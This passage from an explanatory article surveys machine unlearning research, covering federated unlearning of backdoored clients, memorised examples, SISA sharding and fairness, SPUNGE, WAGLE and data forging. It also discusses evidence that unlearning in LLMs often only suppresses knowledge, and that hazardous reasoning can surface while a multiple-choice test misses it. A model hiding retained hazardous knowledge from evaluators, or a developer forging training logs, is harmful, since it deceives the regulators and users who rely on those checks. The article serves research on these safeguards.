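This loss falls from about 0.69 at $q=1$ to zero at $q=0$, so the client can minimise it by ordinary gradient descent. Its slope with respect to $q$ stays between one half and one, so the steps can't grow without limit and no ball is needed.

The second fault arises when a step that worsens the model for the target client also worsens it for others. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the target client's new loss and let the rows of $G$ be the retained clients' gradients. The server looks for the direction $d$ that solves

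$$\min_d\; g_u \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gd = 0,\; \|d\| = \|g_u\|$$

The condition $Gd=0$ makes the step perpendicular to every retained client's gradient, so a small step leaves their losses almost unchanged. Among the directions that meet this condition, the server picks the one that lowers the target client's new loss fastest. During recovery, each retained client removes any part of its update that would move the model back towards the original.

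These repairs lose some of the earlier method's advantages. In Halimi and colleagues' version, the target client does the unlearning alone, whereas FedOSD requires every retained client to send a gradient in every unlearning round. The server must also see each gradient separately, which conflicts with cryptographic aggregation.

The pull back towards the original model does appear in *FUPareto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested both methods with 20 clients, though its team overlaps with FedOSD's. On German traffic signs, Halimi and colleagues' method left backdoor accuracy at 43.1%, against 0.8% for FedOSD. On CIFAR-10, with two of ten clients leaving, the backdoor partly returned during recovery. Membership attacks became more successful when Wang and colleagues replaced their own loss, which stops as soon as the model prefers a wrong label, with FedOSD's. FedOSD's loss drives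 the correct label's probability towards zero, which leaves a statistical mark on the examples the client wanted erased.

### The examples a model memorises

A backdoor is one pattern repeated over many images, and a client's individual records may be harder to remove. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for such records in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*. They give each of the target client's examples a memorisation score, which is the chance that a model trained with the client's data classifies the example correctly, minus the average chance for models trained without those data. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because the model can learn to recognise it from other clients' cat pictures. An unusual picture scores high if the model classifies it correctly only after training on it.

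They then compared unlearned and retrained models on groups of examples sorted by score. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ten clients with similar data, one of which leaves.

| Images | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, Halimi and colleagues | CIFAR-100, retrained | CIFAR-100, Halimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 5% | 12.8 | 58.3 | 23.2 | 51.5 |
| Next 5% | 34.4 | 82.3 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
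| All of the target client's data | 90.3 | 94.9 | 81.4 | 78.9 |
| Ordinary test images | 74.8 | 74.7 | 62.3 | 52.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the method matches retraining's accuracy on test images and comes within five points of it on the target client's data as a whole. But it still classifies more than half of the most memorised images correctly, compared with about one in eight for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average accuracy on the client's data is even more misleading. It is slightly lower for the unlearned model than for the retrained one, which suggests thorough forgetting, but the unlearned model still classifies far more of the memorised images correctly and loses almost ten points on the test set.

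Wei and colleagues argue that unlearning should focus on what was unique to the client and spare what the other clients' data also support. Their method resets the parameters that matter least to the retained clients, then trains the model again. The resulting model classified 20.3% of the most memorised CIFAR-10 images correctly and matched retraining in test accuracy. With FedOSD the figure was 66.8%, worse than with the method it was meant to improve.

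The retrained model's score may be low partly because the test selects images that retrained models tend to get wrong. This selection would not explain the differences between unlearning methods, which are all tested on the same images. In a hospital federation, the highest-scoring images would tend to be scans of unusual patients, whose records are also the hardest to anonymize.

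## Baracaldo's later work on unlearning in large language models

From late 2023, most of Baracaldo's papers on unlearning dealt with large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of documents. When a hospital leaves a federation, the model should forget exactly that hospital's records. A language model has no departing client whose data defines what to forget. Its developer may want to remove a person's details, a copyrighted novel, dangerous biological knowledge or a tendency to insult people, and nobody can list every document that contributed to that tendency.

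Developers therefore work from samples. They collect a forget set $D_f$ of unwanted text and a retain set $D_r$ of text the model should still handle well, then look for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The loss $\ell_f$ encourages forgetting, $\ell_r$ encourages keeping everything else intact, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. According to *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), most leading methods follow this pattern and differ in how they define the two losses. The loss $\ell_r$ serves the same purpose as the ball and the recovery rounds in the federated method.

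Retraining is no longer a practical check either. IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, an article that quotes Baracaldo, says it takes months and costs millions of dollars. For a behaviour such as toxicity, comparison with a retrained model isn't well defined, because someone would first have to decide which documents to leave out. Baracaldo and her co-authors raised this problem of scope in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They list it among the questions researchers had overlooked, along with what the model should answer instead of the forgotten material and how well unlearning withstands deliberate attacks. They expect unlearning to become a valuable tool, but conclude that further progress requires rethinking the paradigm.

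### Exact deletion from separate shards

*FairSISA*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper by Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues, studies SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a way to delete data exactly. Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA in 2021. The four IBM researchers who wrote *FairSISA* also designed the federated method.

SISA divides the training data at random into $S$ shards and trains a separate model on each. To classify a new text, it takes a majority vote of the models' predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a copy after each, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before training on the slice that contained the example.

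The deletion is exact because the models are separate and only their votes are combined. Unlike a client's update in a federation, a deleted example has influenced only one model, which the developer replaces.

With $n$ shards, training each model takes $1/n$ of the computation of a full training run, and a deletion requires repeating half of one model's training on average, as *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) explains. Five shards would cut the computation for a deletion to about a tenth of full retraining, but every query would have to pass through five models. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SISA as not very practical for large language models because of the resources needed for storage, retraining and use. Kadhe and colleagues left out the slicing because saving a copy of a language model after every slice would take too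 much storage.

Kadhe and colleagues also did not test SISA on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, although they motivate the paper with the sensitive text that models absorb then. They took three small models that others had already pre-trained (BERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT2) and applied SISA only to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task. Every shard's copy therefore contains whatever the model absorbed in pre-training, and retraining one shard would not remove it.

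### What sharding does to fairness

The main question in *FairSISA* is whether splitting the data makes a classifier less fair. Kadhe and colleagues trained the models to recognise toxic posts in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. They measured fairness by equalized odds, which requires the classifier to make errors at the same rates in two groups, here posts that mention religion (or race) and posts that do not. If $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the classifier flags a post, $Y$ is the true label and $A$ is the group, the condition is

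$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$ this compares how many toxic posts the classifier catches in each group, and for $y=0$ how many harmless posts it wrongly flags.

Kadhe and colleagues compared one, three, five and seven shards, averaging over five runs. Accuracy generally fell as the number of shards rose. Fairness varied widely without such a trend, but some splits clearly made it worse. BERT with three shards, for example, was consistently less fair about religion than a single model. Dawen Zhang and colleagues had earlier studied smaller models in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) and found that SISA had no significant effect on fairness in initial training. A developer therefore can't predict the harm to fairness from the number of shards and has to measure it.

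To repair the damage without retraining, Kadhe and colleagues adapted a correction that Hardt, Price and Srebro published in 2016. It changes some of the classifier's answers at random, with a probability that depends on the answer and the group. Solving a linear program gives the four probabilities that produce the fewest errors while satisfying equalized odds.

Suppose half the posts that mention religion are toxic, and so are half the posts that don't. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts in each group, but wrongly flags 40% of the harmless posts that mention religion and only 20% of the harmless posts that don't. The best correction leaves the results for posts that mention religion unchanged. Among the other posts, it keeps 93.3% of the flags and adds flags to 26.7% of the posts that had none. The classifier then catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 40% of harmless ones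 in both groups. The correction makes the classifier fair by wrongly flagging more of the posts that don't mention religion, because randomly changing its decisions adds no information about which posts are toxic.

With several models, the developer can correct the majority vote, correct each model before the vote, or choose a separate probability for every possible pattern of votes, so that a 3–0 vote counts differently from a 2–1 vote. Kadhe and colleagues prove that the last option, called ensemble post-processing, gives the most accurate fair classifier that can be derived from the votes and the group. For $S$ shards, it needs $2^{S+1}$ probabilities, which is 16 for three shards and 256 for seven, but about two million for twenty.

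In the experiments, correcting each model before the vote generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and correcting the majority vote gave the worst. Ensemble post-processing was usually the most accurate, but only moderately fair. The proof assumes that the developer knows how often each pattern of votes occurs, and estimating these frequencies from a limited sample probably accounts for some of the gap. Ensemble post-processing did better in a test where one shard was balanced and the others were not. A developer might create such shards by grouping the examples most likely to need deletion, which reduces the computation needed to delete them. In this test, the classifiers were much less fair before correction, and ensemble post-processing gave the highest accuracy with substantially less bias.

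### Split, unlearn, merge

Exact deletion is little help when the goal is to remove a behaviour. *Split, Unlearn, Merge* (Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), presented at an ICML workshop on foundation models, uses an approximate framework called SPUNGE to address toxicity and hazardous knowledge. It shares two authors, Kadhe and Baracaldo, with the federated paper. Neither *FairSISA* nor the SPUNGE paper cites the federated method, so the shared authors are better evidence of continuity than anything in the texts.

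SPUNGE works on top of an existing unlearning method. The developer splits the unwanted text by some attribute, such as the group an insult is aimed at, and unlearns each part separately, always starting from the same original model. The developer then merges the resulting models into one. Kadhe and colleagues tried this with two methods:

- Task vector negation (TVN) fine-tunes the model on the unwanted text, records how the parameters change, and applies the change in reverse: $\theta_u = \theta_0 - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)$. This is the same idea as the reversed update that Mora and colleagues use in federated learning.
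- Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. On unwanted text, it pushes the activations at one layer towards a random vector. On other text, it keeps them close to their original values.

For toxicity, they used ToxiGen, a collection of mostly subtle hate speech, and split it by five targets: Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities. They used a separate classifier to measure how many of the model's completions were toxic. For hazardous knowledge, they split the text into biosecurity and cybersecurity and tested the model on WMDP, multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of knowledge useful in building weapons. They tested Zephyr-7b-beta and Llama2-7b, which each have about seven billion parameters. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

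| Test | Original | RMU | SPUNGE with RMU | TVN | SPUNGE with TVN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, Zephyr | 20.48 | 14.61 | 9.89 | 5.65 | 3.88 |
| Toxic completions, Llama2 | 15.95 | – | – | 4.26 | 2.96 |
| Biosecurity answers, Zephyr | 63.55 | 31.26 | 27.57 | – | – |
| Cybersecurity answers, Zephyr | 43.63 | 27.62 | 26.47 | – | – |

The gaps exist because the underlying methods failed. Kadhe and colleagues couldn't find good settings for RMU on Llama2, and in early trials TVN failed to remove hazardous knowledge without harming the model.

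SPUNGE improved every result, but the reported 32% reduction in toxicity for RMU is relative, with toxic completions falling from 14.61% to 9.89%. Guessing would score 25% on the four-option WMDP questions, so RMU alone had already removed most of what the test can detect. With TVN on Zephyr, splitting may not account for all of the gain, because Kadhe and colleagues trained the split version at five times the learning rate of the ordinary version to make up for the smaller datasets. They list no such difference for Llama2, so its drop in toxicity from 4.26% to 2.96% is the cleaner comparison.

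### Merging compared with federated averaging

SPUNGE combines its models with TIES-Merging, a technique by Yadav and colleagues. Let $\tau_i$ be the change that unlearning part $i$ made to the original parameters $\theta_0$. TIES first sets the smaller entries of each $\tau_i$ to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining entries and averages only those with the same sign as the total. It scales the averages and adds them to $\theta_0$.

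If TIES kept every change, all the changes agreed in sign and the scale were one, the result would be

$$\theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

which is exactly one round of federated averaging among $n$ equally weighted clients. The two part ways when changes conflict. Suppose three parts change a parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. Federated averaging moves it by 0.1, because the changes partly cancel. TIES discards the negative change and moves it by 0.3.

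SPUNGE also merges models only once, whereas federated learning averages them after every round. In SPUNGE, one developer holds all the data, so splitting it has no privacy purpose. SPUNGE and federated learning are similar in the arithmetic they use to combine models that started from the same point.

### IBM's headline figures

IBM's article reports that Baracaldo's team cut a Llama model's toxicity from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds, without affecting its accuracy on other tasks. The article doesn't name the experiment, but the closest match in the SPUNGE paper is a second toxicity test on Llama2-7b, in which Kadhe and colleagues split the data into subtle and explicit hate speech. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 15.95% to 4.81%, compared with 8.42% using TVN alone. Only the final figures agree, and the paper gives no running time, so the 224 seconds may come from another experiment.

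If this is the right test, the claim about other tasks is too strong. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks fell only from 56.29% to 55.23%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by nearly three quarters, from 15.01% to 4.16%. The average changed little because scores on several other benchmarks rose or barely moved.

### Choosing which weights to change

Much of this collateral damage occurs because unlearning changes weights that other abilities also depend on. *WAGLE* (2024), which Baracaldo wrote with Jinghan Jia, Sijia Liu and others for the main NeurIPS conference, presents a method for estimating which weights matter most for the unwanted material and changing only those.

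A weight may matter both for what the model should forget and for what it should retain, so WAGLE scores weights by solving two linked problems. The inner problem keeps the model good at what it should retain, and the outer problem measures how much adjusting a weight would help unlearning, given the solution to the inner one. Jia and colleagues then run an ordinary unlearning method on the selected weights only. They compare this with changing all weights, choosing weights at random and choosing the largest. They report improvements across several unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, on WMDP and on text from the Harry Potter books. Wei and colleagues later took a related approach in federated learning, resetting the parameters that mattered least to the retained clients.

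### Proving that a model never used some data

A regulator may ask a developer to show that a model did not learn from certain records. The developer could hand over a training log, which lists the batch of data used at each step and the resulting model. The regulator would then repeat the steps and check that the results match.

Data forging is an attack on this procedure. The developer replaces a batch that contains forbidden records with a harmless batch that changes the model in almost the same way. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes it as a game in which the forger wins if the error stays within the verifier's tolerance $\varepsilon$. A tolerance of zero may be unrealistic because computers round numbers slightly differently, but a large tolerance makes forgery easier. A successful forger could claim to have deleted data that still affect the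 model.

Baracaldo and her three co-authors on the federated method worked on this question with Mohamed Suliman and Douglas Leith. Their 2024 workshop paper is titled *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think*, according to ML Anthology's *Baracaldo, Nathalie*, an undated list of her publications. Later theory also suggests that forging is hard. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the set of data points that can stand in for a given one shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$ or faster, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the model's update. With $d-r=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this factor is $10^{-100}$. Nobody would find such a point by chance, but the result does not rule out constructing one deliberately.

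If training logs are hard to forge, they are worth keeping as evidence of what went into a model. They are less useful for approximate unlearning, where a log would prove only that the developer ran certain steps, not that those steps removed anything. A verifier also needs the data to repeat the steps, which in a federation would mean showing the departing hospital's records to an outsider to prove that their influence had been removed from the model.

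### Removed or only hidden

In the IBM article, Baracaldo says that whatever a model learns, good or bad, "will stick". She values unlearning because developers can keep filtering their data and still "patch" the model to remove everything unwanted when something goes wrong. She also calls the methods "still in their infancy" and says they don't yet scale well. The article is undated but mentions SPUNGE, so it was published no earlier than June 2024, when that paper appeared. In an October post on IBM's community site, *Why we're teaching LLMs to forget things*, Kush (2024) described the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted information.

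Much of the evidence since then suggests that current methods fall short of that goal. Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, describe hundreds of small experiments over eight months. Almost every method made the model do badly on the forget set, but a little further fine-tuning usually restored its accuracy almost at once. They conclude that the methods had hidden the abilities rather than removed them. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, an undated paper from Amazon researchers, likewise suggests that in language models, gradient ascent, the central step of the federated method, works by teaching the model to recognise the target data and suppress related output.

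Quick recovery is inconclusive if the fine-tuning data contain the unlearned facts, because the model may simply be learning them again. Recovery from unrelated data is much harder to explain as relearning, since those data can't teach the missing facts. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), which Baracaldo co-wrote, cites a case in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the unlearned information. This is the best evidence here that the knowledge had stayed in the model.

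*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2025) found that models that withheld an answer still computed the correct one in their middle layers and suppressed it only at the last layer. These models had learned to forget when instructed to in the prompt, so they needed to keep the knowledge for other prompts. The result shows how suppression can work, but it is weaker evidence about methods such as RMU that interfere with earlier layers.

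How much the difference matters depends on who has the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may be satisfied if toxicity stays hidden, because users can't fine-tune the model. Suppression is a weaker safeguard once the company publishes the weights, and it would not satisfy someone who wants their personal data removed from the model.

Baracaldo's 2025 paper introduces ILU, a method designed to keep later training from undoing unlearning. ILU draws on invariant risk minimisation, a technique for finding solutions that hold up across different settings. During unlearning, it adds a penalty computed on one unrelated fine-tuning dataset, which favours solutions that such training would not undo. The protection also extended to fine-tuning tasks that were not used during unlearning. On WMDP, ILU was on average 23% more robust than RMU across six fine-tuning tasks. This is a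 real improvement over a weak baseline, but it does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, material it was meant to forget can also surface in that reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore requires unlearning to remove the forget set's influence from both the reasoning and the final answer. A test such as WMDP, which scores only the chosen option, would miss the hazardous knowledge of a model that works through the hazardous steps and then picks the wrong option.

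Researchers working with Olmo, a language model whose training data are public, found that facts which appear more often in those data are harder to erase, according to its developer, Ai2. *Learn to be Unlearned*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, attributes such difficulties to the way a network spreads each piece of information over many parameters that also serve other purposes. It proposes grouping the training texts by meaning and giving each group its own block of parameters, which resembles sharding inside a single model. Like SISA, this method requires the developer to prepare for deletion before training, so it can't be used on an existing model.
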